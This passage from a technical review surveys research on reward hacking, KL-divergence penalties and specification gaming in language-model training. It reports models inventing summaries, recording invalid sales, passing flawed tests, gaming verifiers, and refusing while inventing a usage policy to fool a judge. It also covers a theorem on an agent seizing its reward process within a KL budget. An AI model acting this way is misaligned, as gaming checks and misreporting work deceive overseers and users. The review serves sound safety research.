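where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a particular prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, more divergence can't raise the limit on real improvement, but the policy can still use it to exploit errors in the proxy. Ten times as much data justifies only about 2.3 more nats. The predicted pattern fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons well, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. Developers could use such a rule to set a KL limit without first finding the exploits, provided the rewards are light-tailed.

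### Comparing visited states instead of actions

The standard KL penalty compares the actions two policies would take in the same situation. In a long task, small differences between actions can add up to a large difference in outcomes. Suppose an insulin controller's doses vary randomly with a standard deviation of one unit, and a new policy gives 0.2 units less on average. The divergence is only 0.02 nats per dose, but after 100 doses the patient has received, on average, 20 units less insulin.

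*Correlated Proxies* describes this problem in a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes. The proxy reward emphasised saving money on insulin. One policy gave doses close to the base policy's but left patients with glucose levels far outside the healthy range. The paper proposes comparing the policies' *occupancy measures*, which describe how often each policy visits each state or takes each action there. Glucose levels are part of the state, so this comparison detects the harm.

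The paper also replaces KL with the χ² divergence. As a state becomes more common under the new policy than under the base policy, the penalty on it rises with the logarithm of the ratio under KL, but with the ratio itself under χ². This change allows a guarantee. If the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of r under the base policy, then

true gain ≥ (1/r) · (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)·χ²))

with both gains in standard deviations. For r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and a χ² of 1, the true reward must rise by at least 0.5. If χ² is 4, the bound is −0.25, so the formula no longer guarantees any improvement. The paper proves that almost no penalty on action distributions can give a comparable guarantee in general.

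The experiments compared the true reward of policies under different penalties, with higher values being better:

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Best penalty on visited states or state-action pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 |
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |

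The ordinary KL penalty prevented the disasters that occurred without any penalty, but in glucose control and pandemic policy it also prevented nearly all improvement over the base policy. For each method, these results use the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, which designers normally can't observe.

For a chatbot that answers a single prompt, comparing actions is equivalent to comparing visited states. In the chatbot test, the KL penalty raised the true reward from 9.16 without a penalty to 16.81, slightly above the base policy's 16.37. The paper predicts that the two comparisons will diverge as developers train agents on long conversations and tool use. However, Kwa and colleagues note that heavy tails remain a problem for KL even when it compares visited states.

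### Current training with and without a KL penalty

Recent experimental results differ on how much a KL penalty reduces reward hacking. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) found a large benefit in one setting. They trained small Qwen models on grade-school mathematics, using another language model to judge the answers. Without a penalty, the models learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented HTML tags. Training this way lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter model's true accuracy from 37.5% to 1.9%, while training with a KL penalty raised it to 55.5%.

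The benefit was much smaller for a model with 0.5 billion parameters, which reached 24.2% with the penalty and 20.7% without it. When a simple rule checked the answers instead of a judge, the penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy from 52.1% to 44.2%. The penalty limits learning as well as exploits, and a more reliable grader leaves fewer exploits to prevent.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained against a judge that was easy to hack and found similar hacking at every KL weight they tried, from 0 to 0.1. These weights may have been too small. In the formula for the optimal policy, a weight of 0.1 still lets one extra point of reward multiply the odds of a response by about 22,000. This is only a rough guide, because their training method rescales the rewards within each group of attempts.

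The results may be easier to reconcile if a KL penalty works mainly like early stopping, as Gao and colleagues found. In Ackermann and colleagues' experiment with a judge, accuracy without a penalty peaked early and then fell as training continued. A strong enough penalty can keep the policy near such a peak, so it looks very effective when researchers compare models at the end of training. A weak penalty only delays the decline. If this explanation is right, developers might get much of the same benefit by stopping training in time, if they could reliably tell when true performance began to fall.

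Ackermann and colleagues also found that the direction a policy moves in can matter more than the distance. One of their methods periodically replaced the reference policy with the current one, which let the model drift much further from where it began. On a summarization task, this raised one model's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%. Weakening the ordinary penalty did not raise it as much.

Their main proposal, *gradient regularization*, penalises sharp peaks in the proxy reward, where a small change in the model would greatly change its score. They argue that such peaks are often errors in the proxy. With this penalty and no KL term, the larger mathematics model reached 67.8%. The method could still fail if an exploit lies on a broad plateau, because the penalty would not distinguish it from a real improvement.

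Many developers now leave out the KL penalty, for several reasons. *DAPO* (2025), a widely used training recipe, omits it because a model that learns to reason at length has to move far from its starting point anyway. To avoid reward hacking, *DAPO* relies on a rule that checks the final answer. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) adds that others have argued for dropping the penalty to allow more exploration and save memory. Without the penalty, the grader has to provide nearly all of the protection against reward hacking. That may be enough for mathematics problems with known answers, but the coding agents described earlier repeatedly exploited graders that also followed fixed rules.

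Developers who keep a KL term for stability may need to give it only a very small weight. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), a weight of 0.0001 was enough to prevent training from collapsing. By the formula above, a weight that small would do almost nothing to prevent an exploit that scores noticeably higher. The developers saw reward hacking during training. The model sometimes left its reasoning section empty, and when they added a reward for length, it sometimes collected that reward by adding extra empty tags.

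Liu and colleagues used no KL penalty in their main experiments, and one of their models learned a more elaborate exploit. This model, Llama-3.1-8B trained with a judge that reasons before it scores, learned to refuse a request, invent a usage policy that the request supposedly violated, and declare the refusal appropriate. The much larger model used as the gold standard gave these responses high scores. So did GPT-4.1, the judge in a public benchmark, where the Llama model won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash.

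## Can an optimizer exploit errors in the KL penalty itself?

Heavy-tailed errors in the reward can defeat a KL penalty even when the penalty is exact. The penalty can also be wrong. The reference policy may not be safe to stay close to, since it is usually a model that only imitates people, and the divergence may be measured inaccurately.

### A reference policy that only imitates

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues study the first problem in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2024). Their trusted policy τ is the behaviour of people whom the designers trust to avoid certain bad outcomes. The reference policy π₀ is a model trained to predict what those people do. Designers would like to keep KL(π‖τ) small, so that the agent acts much as those people would, but they can only limit KL(π‖π₀).

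Training an imitator makes KL(τ‖π₀) small. It heavily penalises the model for giving a low probability to something people did, and only slightly for giving a little probability to something they never do. Cohen and colleagues use a case with two actions to prove that this is not enough. Suppose the trusted people never take a harmful action, the imitator takes it 0.5% of the time, and the agent copies the imitator exactly. Then

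KL(π‖π₀) = 0

KL(τ‖π₀) = ln(1/0.995) ≈ 0.005 nats

KL(π‖τ) = ∞

The third value is infinite because the agent sometimes does something that has zero probability under τ. A better imitator might take the harmful action only one time in a million, which would bring the second value even closer to zero, but the third would still be infinite.

An agent that copies the imitator does little harm in this example, but an agent that gains from the harmful action can take it more often. An agent that takes it every time has a divergence from the imitator of ln 200, or about 5.3 nats, which is well within the range of 0 to 10 that Hugging Face recommends.

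If the reference were the trusted policy itself, even a very loose KL limit would rule out the harmful action. Other measures of distance lack this advantage. Total variation distance, for example, adds up the differences in probability between two policies. Cohen and colleagues prove that if designers limit this distance instead of KL, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise the flawed reward, even when the reference is a perfect copy of the trusted policy.

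### What the agent can do after an unprecedented event

The paper's main theorem assumes an idealised imitator that uses *Solomonoff induction*. This method considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far. It gives a program of ℓ bits an initial weight of 2^(−ℓ), so shorter programs count for more, then shifts weight towards the programs that predicted the data well. No real computer can run it in full, but it is a standard model of very careful and open-minded prediction.

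The theorem measures complexity in the same way. The complexity K of something is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. An event E is any condition on the agent's history that a program can check, such as that the agent is about to send an email to the White House.

Suppose that E happens for the first time. Let V* be the highest expected utility the agent could then achieve, according to the imitator's own predictions of the world. Theorem 1 states that for any target v below V*, some policy π has an expected utility above v and a divergence of

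KL(π‖π₀) < Δ · ln 2 nats, where Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(v·p) + d

U is the agent's goal, p is the probability that the imitator assigned to the history so far, and d is a constant for the code that performs the search. The divergence is the total over the rest of the agent's life. The paper states a looser bound of Δ/ln 2, but its proof gives the one shown here.

The proof pairs every program in the imitator's mixture with a modified version:

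1. The modified program behaves exactly like the original until E happens. After that, it searches for a policy that achieves more than v and follows it.
2. The modification takes at most Δ extra bits, so the modified program starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original.
3. Until E happens, the two programs make the same predictions, so no amount of data can favour one over the other.
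4. When E happens, at least a 2^(−Δ) share of the imitator's total weight therefore predicts that the people will start pursuing U.
5. An agent that does pursue U has a divergence of at most ln(2^Δ), which is Δ · ln 2.

If Δ were 100 bits, the agent could abandon human-like behaviour with a total KL penalty of at most 69 nats, however many actions it had left. This would hold even though the people never behaved like this, because the imitator only has data on them from before E.

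Δ is likely to be small for the goals of most concern in the paper, because a program that adds up rewards is very short. If the agent could permanently secure the maximum reward by taking control of the process that sets its reward, and was clever enough to see this, a KL limit might still allow it to do so. Even if it didn't start in a new situation, it could imitate the reference policy, which adds nothing to the divergence, until a simple unprecedented event occurred. It could then use its whole KL allowance.

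The paper calls d small but does not estimate it. If the extra code were a kilobyte, or 8,000 bits, the bound would be about 5,500 nats, far more than developers normally allow for one response. But a long-running agent allowed 0.01 nats per token would accumulate an allowance of 5,500 nats after about 550,000 tokens.

Capping the reward prevents the heavy-tailed failure but not this one, because the theorem already assumes that utility lies between 0 and 1. Like the heavy-tailed result, the theorem proves that a bad policy exists within the limit, but not that training will find it. Finding it could take a lot of search, which a KL penalty does not penalize. A separate penalty on thinking might therefore make this loophole harder to find, at least for an agent that doesn't already suspect it exists.

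### Why more training data helps so little

The amount of training data does not appear in the bound. Training the imitator on more human behaviour helps only because more of the simple events will already have happened, so the next unprecedented one takes more bits to describe. Cohen and colleagues suggest comparing the simplest thing that happened to you for the first time last month with the simplest thing that happened to you for the first time in your second month of life.

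This effect is provably extremely slow. The complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, including the logarithm of the logarithm of the amount of data. The proof uses events of the form "step T has arrived", each of which happens only once and is about as complex as the number T. Some later step always has a simple number. After a million steps the agent can wait for step 10⁹, and after that for step 10¹⁰⁰. Designers who wanted to keep the KL limit below the complexity of every such event could therefore hardly raise it, however much data they collected.

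An agent that runs only briefly may never reach the next round number, but any other simple event would serve the same purpose. The paper compares this to self-driving cars, which still encounter unprecedented road conditions despite being trained on enormous datasets.

### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested whether real models behave similarly by training an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. The base version of Mixtral, an open language model, wrote the student's replies and served as the teacher's reference policy. After each reply, a small sentiment model gave the teacher a reward between 0 and 1, depending on how positive the student sounded. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

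Cohen and colleagues first tried the usual method, a constant KL penalty on every token, but couldn't find a suitable weight. Once the agent discovered a strategy with a high enough reward, the reward outweighed the penalty. A weight large enough to prevent this kept the agent from learning anything. Others have adjusted the weight during training. Lambert describes how the first project to train language models on human feedback used a controller to hold the KL near a target. Cohen and colleagues instead built a limit into the agent's network, which gave the agent a fixed KL budget for the whole episode.

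With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and many such replies fit into one episode when both sides are silent. The agent used much of its budget on the first few empty messages. After that, the transcript was largely silence, so Mixtral predicted more silence, and further empty messages added little to the divergence. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more replies, and nearly all of the divergence from this change came at the moment of the switch. A budget of 10 nats was too small for the agent to change the spacing or reliably silence the student, but it still used almost all of that budget moving towards silence.

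The researchers had GPT-3.5-turbo compare pairs of transcripts. It usually preferred the teacher that had departed less from Mixtral:

| Comparison | First teacher judged better | First teacher judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral against the 10-nat agent | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Mixtral against the 20-nat agent | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent against the 20-nat agent | 82.3% | 85.7% |

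They also retrained the agents on episodes of 512 tokens with the same total budgets, which halved the average divergence per token. Even so, the share of empty messages stayed about the same for the 10-nat agent and rose for the 20-nat agent, because more of the conversation came after the switch. They therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence instead of the average per token.

The experiment also suggests that the agent moved further from real people than from the model that imitates them. A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to a rate of one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even that fraction of the conversations Mixtral learned from has a teacher who keeps saying nothing to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you". They could not measure the divergence from the original conversations, so this is their judgement.

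The experiment is only loosely connected to the theorem. Mixtral is not an explicit Bayesian predictor, let alone Solomonoff induction, and the authors consider both it and their training method too weak to show the full failure. They ran only three experiments with 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the four because its agent earned much less reward than the others. The experiment also does not test the premise that policies with nearly the highest possible reward are simple *because* they are nearly optimal, since silence is simple for other reasons. The results do support the claim that an agent can use a small KL budget to push an imitator into simple behaviour that the people it imitates would hardly ever show.

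### A reference policy that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose using a pessimistic imitator as the reference. It keeps a set of the most credible models of the people it imitates and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. They sum up the resulting rule for the agent as "Don't do anything I mightn't do". An ordinary Bayesian imitator instead averages the predictions of many models, so an action gets some probability if any model with some weight assigns it some.

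For example, suppose that three credible models disagree about what a trusted programmer would do next:

| Action | Model A | Model B | Model C | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improve the algorithm | 90% | 80% | 70% | 70% |
| Run the tests | 10% | 15% | 10% | 10% |
| Edit the grader | 0% | 5% | 20% | 0% |

The imitator's probabilities add up to only 80%, and it asks a person for help with the remaining 20% probability. An equally weighted average would have assigned about 8% probability to editing the grader, which an agent could raise to 100% with a KL divergence of only 2.5 nats.

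The guarantee follows from taking the minimum. If one of the models in the set is a correct model of the trusted people, then the imitator never gives an action more probability than they do. The ratio of the agent's probability to the reference probability is then at least as large when the reference is the imitator as when it is the people themselves. As a result,

KL(π‖pessimistic imitator) ≥ KL(π‖τ)

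Any policy within a given KL budget of the imitator is therefore within the same budget of the people being imitated, so the agent can't do anything those people would never do.

This works only if the correct model stays in the set. The method ranks the models by their current weight and includes a model if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. The correct model then stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that α is smaller than δ times the model's initial weight. This can require an extremely small α. If the shortest correct model takes 1,000 bits, its initial weight is only 2^(−1000). With such a small α, the set can include many poor models until data lowers their weight, and each one that disagrees with the rest makes the imitator ask for help more often.

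The probability of asking for help falls over time. Its cube, summed over all steps, is finite, so the probability can exceed any fixed level only a finite number of times. But if the models disagree enough, the imitator may give every action a probability of zero, and the agent must then stop and wait for a person. The agent may also be less capable, since the rule excludes useful strategies that no person would have used.

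A more immediate problem is that nobody knows how to build such an imitator. The exact version is intractable, and the paper offers no practical approximation or test. A group of separately trained models might be a start, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the group covers every important possibility.

### Estimating the divergence from samples

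Even with an ideal reference policy, developers can't calculate the exact KL divergence of a language model, because it is a sum over every text the model could write. They sample some responses and average an estimate calculated from each. Three formulas are common. The table applies them to the earlier example in which use of the timer exploit rises from 1% to 50%, a true divergence of 1.61 nats:

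| Estimate | If the sample is the exploit | If the sample is honest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain: ln(π/π₀) | 3.91 | −0.68 | 1.61 |
| Variance-reduced: ln(π/π₀) + π₀/π − 1 | 2.93 | 0.30 | 1.61 |
| Squared: ½·[ln(π/π₀)]² | 7.65 | 0.23 | 3.94 |

Half of the plain estimates are negative here, although the true divergence never is. This noise is harmless as long as the samples come from the trained policy, because the average is still correct. The variance-reduced estimate is never negative and is also correct on average, but Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) show in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* that its variance can be unbounded.

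The average can become wrong when developers change how the model generates text. Hugging Face warns about top-k sampling, which picks only from the k most probable tokens. Suppose k is 1 and the reference policy gives one token a probability of 90%. The trained model could lower this to 30% and spread the rest thinly over other tokens. It would still write the same token every time, because that token would remain the most probable. The plain estimate would be ln(0.3/0.9), or −1.10 nats, although the true divergence between the two models would be at least 1.03 nats. Over 100 such tokens, a penalty with a weight of 0.1 would become a bonus of 11 points.

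A minimum length can cause the same problem. If the software ignores the token that ends a response until the text is long enough, the model can put most of its probability on that token. The tokens it then writes have very low probabilities, which makes the estimate negative. Hugging Face recommends turning off both settings during training and sampling from the model's full distribution, which usually avoids the problem. Its page explains how a model could exploit these settings, but reports no measured run in which one did.

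### Correct estimates with the wrong effect on training

An estimate of the KL divergence can be right on average and still push training in the wrong direction. A change to the policy affects the divergence by changing both the log-ratio of each response and how often the model gives that response. If developers put the estimate directly into the training loss, standard software accounts only for the change in log-ratios. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, work out the gradient each formula produces in this case.

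The plain estimate has no effect on average, because making one response more probable makes others less probable, and the effects on the estimate cancel out. The penalty then adds only noise, whatever its weight. When Tang and Munos used this method to reduce the divergence in a small test with 100 possible actions, the divergence rose, probably because the policy drifted at random.

The variance-reduced estimate penalises the reversed divergence, KL(π₀‖π). The squared estimate, whose value is biased, has the correct effect. Swapping the direction can matter a great deal for reward hacking. Under the reversed penalty, the optimal policy gives each response a probability of β·π₀(x)/(λ − U(x)), where λ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the two-outcome example, where the exploit scores one point more than honest work, the results are:

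| β | Exploit use under the intended penalty | Exploit use under the reversed penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 6.9% | 51% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 80% |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 90% |

If a designer chose β = 0.5 to keep the exploit rare, the policy would still use it about half the time. The reversed penalty is weaker here because it averages over the reference policy's responses, where the exploit rarely appears.

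The effect on language models depends on how far training moves them. Tang and Munos found little difference between the variance-reduced and correct versions when they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics and it stayed close to its reference. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to match a 70-billion-parameter one, the variance-reduced version did little to lower the intended divergence. They note that the error may affect several open training libraries, as well as GRPO, the training method that DeepSeek popularised. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, similarly argue that researchers may choose a formula for methods such as GRPO because it estimates the divergence well, and overlook its role as a training loss.

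Developers can also subtract the estimate from the reward. *A Comedy of Estimators* compares this with putting the estimate in the loss, using two models trained on mathematics problems. Subtracting the plain estimate from the reward gives the correct effect on average, and training was stable. Putting it in the loss often made training unstable. With the variance-reduced estimate, training was stable when the estimate was in the loss, but partially or completely collapsed at every weight tested when it was in the reward.

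The paper attributes this collapse to large bias and variance in the updates. For a single decision, its formula implies that training lowers KL(π‖π₀) − KL(π₀‖π) instead of KL(π‖π₀) alone. This difference can be negative. For example, if the reference policy chooses an option half the time and the new policy chooses it only 1% of the time, the difference is 0.64 − 1.61, or about −0.98 nats. The penalty then rewards the new policy for abandoning options the reference policy chooses, even though every individual estimate is positive.

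### Has a model exploited the estimate?

There appears to be no well-documented case of a model learning to gain reward by lowering the estimate while the true divergence stayed high. Ou, Han and colleagues (2025) report the closest case in *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective*. They trained a diffusion language model, which fills in masked text over several steps, to solve Sudoku puzzles. With the plain estimate in the loss, the estimated divergence fell far below zero while the updates grew out of control. The reward rose at first, then fluctuated sharply and collapsed to zero. With the squared estimate, training was stable and reached the highest reward.

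The negative reading was certainly wrong. Ou and colleagues conclude that the policy was drifting without any constraint, but they did not measure the true divergence. They also had to approximate the probability of each text, because diffusion models do not provide it directly, and this may have added to the error. The model gained nothing in the end, so the run is better evidence that the penalty was broken than that the model benefited from exploiting it.

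Reusing old samples may make such failures more likely. To save time, developers often make several updates using responses from a slightly older version of the policy. With the plain estimate in the loss, each update can lower the estimate by making those old responses less probable, which may move the policy away from the reference. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) shows that reusing samples biases the updates from all three formulas, though usually least for the squared one. It proposes reporting the variance-reduced estimate while training on the gradient of the squared one.

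None of these errors requires the model to reason about its penalty, because ordinary training updates follow whatever the formula rewards. Penalizing the model's thinking would therefore not prevent them, but measuring the divergence more accurately can. Amini and colleagues sample whole responses but calculate the exact divergence over all possible next tokens at each position. This estimate is correct on average, is never negative, and has a variance no higher than the plain estimate's, without extra computation. When they trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews, using the same approach for the updates made training more stable and more often gave the best available trade-off between reward and divergence. But if the reference policy is only an imitation, a more accurate estimate still measures the distance from the wrong policy.

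## Do AI models that think less exploit less?

According to the self-protection argument, a model that thinks less will exploit fewer loopholes. Researchers can test part of this prediction because many reasoning models have a setting for how much they think. In a test across eight kinds of task, models exploited flaws somewhat more often when they thought more. Training models to reason had a larger effect.

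### Low and high reasoning effort

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built eight settings where a model can score highly by doing something that its developers or users didn't intend:

| Setting | What counts as an exploit |
|---|---|
| Customer service | Withholding the rating link from rude customers more often than from friendly ones |
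| Data entry | Inventing a summary of an article whose file is empty |
| Email assistant | Hiding an email that recommends a rival email assistant more often than one that recommends a rival Slack assistant |
| Sales | Reaching a quota by recording an invalid sale |
| Easy coding problems | Passing every test, including one that expects a wrong answer |
| Hard coding problems | The same, with harder problems |
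| Multiple choice, score revealed | Choosing a wrong answer that the prompt says will score highly |
| Multiple choice, action rewarded | Choosing a misaligned action that the prompt says will earn a high reward |

In the sales setting, the model plays a sales representative who is $45,000 short of a quarterly quota on the last day. Its emails contain one valid sale, worth about $30,000, and four invalid ones, including a purchase that still needs a chief executive's approval. The model can reach the quota only by recording an invalid sale. In the customer service and email settings, a single choice may have an innocent explanation, so the exploit rate is the difference between two versions of the setting. A model that withheld the rating link from 30% of rude customers and 10% of friendly ones would have an exploit rate of 20%.

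The researchers ran six models at low and high reasoning effort. Two Claude models and Gemini 2.5 Pro had limits of 2,480 reasoning tokens at low effort and 16,000 at high effort. Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's models used their developers' own "low" and "high" levels. All six models had a higher average exploit rate at high effort, but the error bars overlapped for three of them. The difference was largest for OpenAI's models. Each model also exploited less at high effort in at least one setting. In sales, for example, the Claude models exploited less often at high effort, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro exploited more often.

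The two Claude models could also answer without any reasoning. In this mode, they exploited at least as often as they did at high effort, so less thinking does not always mean fewer exploits.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues suggest that reasoning could increase exploitation by helping a model find an exploit, or reduce it by making the model reconsider a habit. In one data-entry run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 noticed that a file was empty, opened the script that would score its work, and saw that the script checked only the format of each answer. It then made up a summary in the right format. But a model that habitually fills in every blank might invent the summary at once, and report the empty file if it thought longer. The measured effect of reasoning effort is the net result of both influences, which may explain why it varies so much between settings.

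Agents often know they are using a shortcut. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and examined 681 runs that two AI judges had both labelled as reward hacking. In 59.3% of them, the agent's own writing named the shortcut or questioned whether the method was valid. These agents had a chance to reconsider and went ahead anyway. However, the sample excludes runs in which an agent reconsidered and dropped the shortcut, so it can't show how often reconsidering leads an agent to do so.

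Research on refusals suggests that models may not often reconsider their decisions when they think. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) reports that models made the same decision to comply or refuse with and without thinking on 70–97% of prompts. Thinking didn't consistently make any model better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Refusing a request differs from passing up an exploit, but a long chain of reasoning evidently doesn't guarantee that a model reconsiders its decision.

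### A clearer effect in one benchmark

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) found a much stronger link between effort and exploitation. They gave models descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and asked for a general rule, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The grader checked only whether the answer labelled the given trains correctly, so a model could pass by listing the eastbound trains by name. To catch this, the researchers renamed all the trains and cars and checked the same answer again, because a genuine rule still works after the renaming but a list of names fails.

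OpenAI's GPT-5-mini took this shortcut 0 times at low effort, 32 times at medium effort and 84 times at high effort. This is close to what the self-protection argument predicts, but it doesn't show that the model needed a long search to think of the shortcut. At low effort, the model may have submitted the first rule it thought of, right or wrong. At high effort, it may have checked its rules, found that they failed, and submitted a list instead. The evidence also comes from a single benchmark.

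The models that never took the shortcut included GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, which don't write out long reasoning first, but also Ministral, a reasoning model. Helff and colleagues attribute the difference to training. The models that cheated had learned to reason through reinforcement learning against automatic graders, and Ministral had not. Thinking at length therefore doesn't seem to be enough to produce this exploit.

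### Easy exploits and thinking without a charge

These experiments provide little evidence about loopholes that are hard to find. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues chose exploits that weaker models could carry out, so that they could compare models of very different ability. They acknowledge that this may miss more complex exploits by the best models. In the stopping model, such easy exploits correspond to a high ε, the share of draws that are loopholes, so even a very short search will often find one. The self-protection argument is most promising for loopholes that take thousands of draws to find, and these experiments did not include any.

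The experiments also capped or adjusted the models' thinking without penalizing them for each token. Under a cap of 16,000 tokens, the ten-thousandth token carries no penalty, so the model has no reason to stop once it has a good enough plan. A per-token penalty would give it a reason to stop when the benefit of more thinking is smaller than the penalty.

A cap on thinking tokens may not change how much a model thinks. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 limits of 32,000 and 4,000 thinking tokens per request. The model used a median of 420 tokens per turn under the higher limit and 387 under the lower one, and the paper treats the two sets of runs as samples of the same model. If the Claude and Gemini models in the exploit experiments also tended to stop well before 2,480 tokens, then the low and high settings differed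 less than their names imply, and the comparison would understate how much thinking matters.

### Harder tasks bring more exploits

The amount of thinking is also hard to separate from the difficulty of the task. Helff and colleagues counted 40 shortcuts across all models in the ten easiest levels of their benchmark and 458 in the ten hardest. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) planted exploits in three puzzle games and varied the difficulty, for example by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle. For most combinations of model and game, the hack rate rose steadily with difficulty.

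Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, report a similar pattern for science and mathematics questions. They looked for correct answers that a model reached by an invalid shortcut, such as guessing a formula or trying numbers until one fitted. The rate of such answers was 2.2% on common problems, 28.3% on Olympiad problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard benchmark. Their definition of a shortcut includes guesswork that breaks no explicit rule. Their automatic judge missed about 39% of the shortcuts that human experts identified, so the true rates may be higher.

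These results fit one condition for self-protection, that acceptable honest plans must be common. On a hard task, an agent may reach a shortcut before it finds an honest solution. A penalty on thinking can make this worse, because it prevents the agent from reaching long honest solutions but not short exploits. Ren and colleagues found that weaker models were more likely to take shortcuts on problems they couldn't solve, and a penalty that cuts reasoning short could put a strong model in the same position. GPT-5-mini's results suggest that searching less can reduce exploitation by more than this effect increases it, at least on one benchmark.

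### Exploits learned in training

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found a larger and more consistent effect when they compared models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. They tested four pairs of open models, such as DeepSeek V3 and R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek trained from V3. The later model exploited more in every pair, by between 32% and 170% in relative terms. The 32% increase was for a pair of OLMo models, where the earlier model had already learned to imitate the reasoning of other models. The increases for the other three pairs were at least 56%.

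The increase averaged 301% in coding and 43% in the other settings. The researchers note that many of the training tasks involved coding, so the models may have learned similar exploits during training. Some of the increase may also reflect greater ability, because the earlier models sometimes made too little progress on complicated tasks, such as data entry, to exploit them.

A controlled experiment gives better evidence of cause. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of the same model with different graders. One grader accepted lists of train names, and the other also tested each answer after the renaming. With the first grader, a gap between apparent and real success opened partway through training and kept growing, while with the second it stayed near zero. The training was otherwise identical, so the flawed grader caused the exploit.

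A habit of this kind needs no search when the model uses it, so a charge on deliberation may do little to prevent it. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, show how such a habit forms. They trained two versions of Llama-3.1-8B on the scores of a reward model, one that reasoned before each response and one that did not. They then repeated the training with a planted flaw, adding a bonus of half a standard deviation to any response that contained the word "absolutely". The share of responses with the word changed as follows:

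| Training step | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 1% |
| 40 | 3% | 15% |
| 70 | 19% | 96% |
| 100 | 95% | 96% |

The model that didn't think learned the exploit about 30 steps later than the thinking model, but by step 100 the two were almost equal. It didn't need to think of the exploit, because it was already using the word in 3% of its responses. With the 512 responses per step in the paper's standard set-up, about 15 would have earned the bonus at the start, and each update could make the word more common.

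Without the planted flaw, the results were mixed. Reinforcement learning made the thinking model praise its own answers more often than the other model did, and end more often with an offer meant to keep the user talking. But the thinking model added fewer bullet points, which reward models also tend to overrate.

Penalising a model for each token it produces may even increase the number of behaviours it tries during training. If a developer has a fixed amount of computing power and responses become half as long, the developer can sample about twice as many. For an exploit that appears once in a million attempts, doubling the attempts from 100,000 to 200,000 raises the chance of finding it from about 10% to 18%.

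It remains unclear how much of the increase in exploitation from reasoning training is habit. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues could not tell whether the models had generalised from particular exploits that training rewarded, or had learned a general style of reasoning that makes exploits easier to find. In the second case, a penalty on thinking when the model is used could still reduce exploitation, because the model would have to find each exploit afresh.

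### Charges on thinking in practice

Designers penalized neural networks for computation long before reasoning models existed. Alex Graves introduced adaptive computation time, described earlier, in 2016. DeepMind's PonderNet (2021) learns a probability of stopping at each step, and a KL penalty keeps its stopping times close to a distribution its designers chose. The steps in both systems are built into the network, so software can count them directly. Today's reasoning models think in text, however, so software has to identify which text counts as thinking.

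*Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) gives a standard form of the length penalty. A wrong answer earns nothing, and a correct answer earns

1 − γ·(number of tokens)

where γ is the price of a token. Suppose γ is 0.0001. An honest solution that takes 5,000 tokens earns 0.5, while an exploit that takes 500 tokens and fools the grader earns 0.95. Without the penalty, both would earn 1. The penalty has given the model a new reason to prefer the exploit.

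Exploits often take less reasoning than solving the task. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics and coding tasks with planted loopholes. In one version, the question contained the correct answer disguised as a problem number, and in another, the grader accepted any program that contained the word "else". They then cut off each model's reasoning at various points and made it answer. A model that used the loophole could earn the reward after a small part of its reasoning, while a model that solved the task needed nearly all of it. In the "else" version, the smallest model stopped reasoning altogether.

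The models in this experiment were not penalized for length, and the total length of their reasoning could not be used to tell which ones were cheating. Some wrote a plausible derivation for an answer they already had. A length penalty would reward such a model for leaving out the derivation, which would increase the exploit's advantage over honest work.

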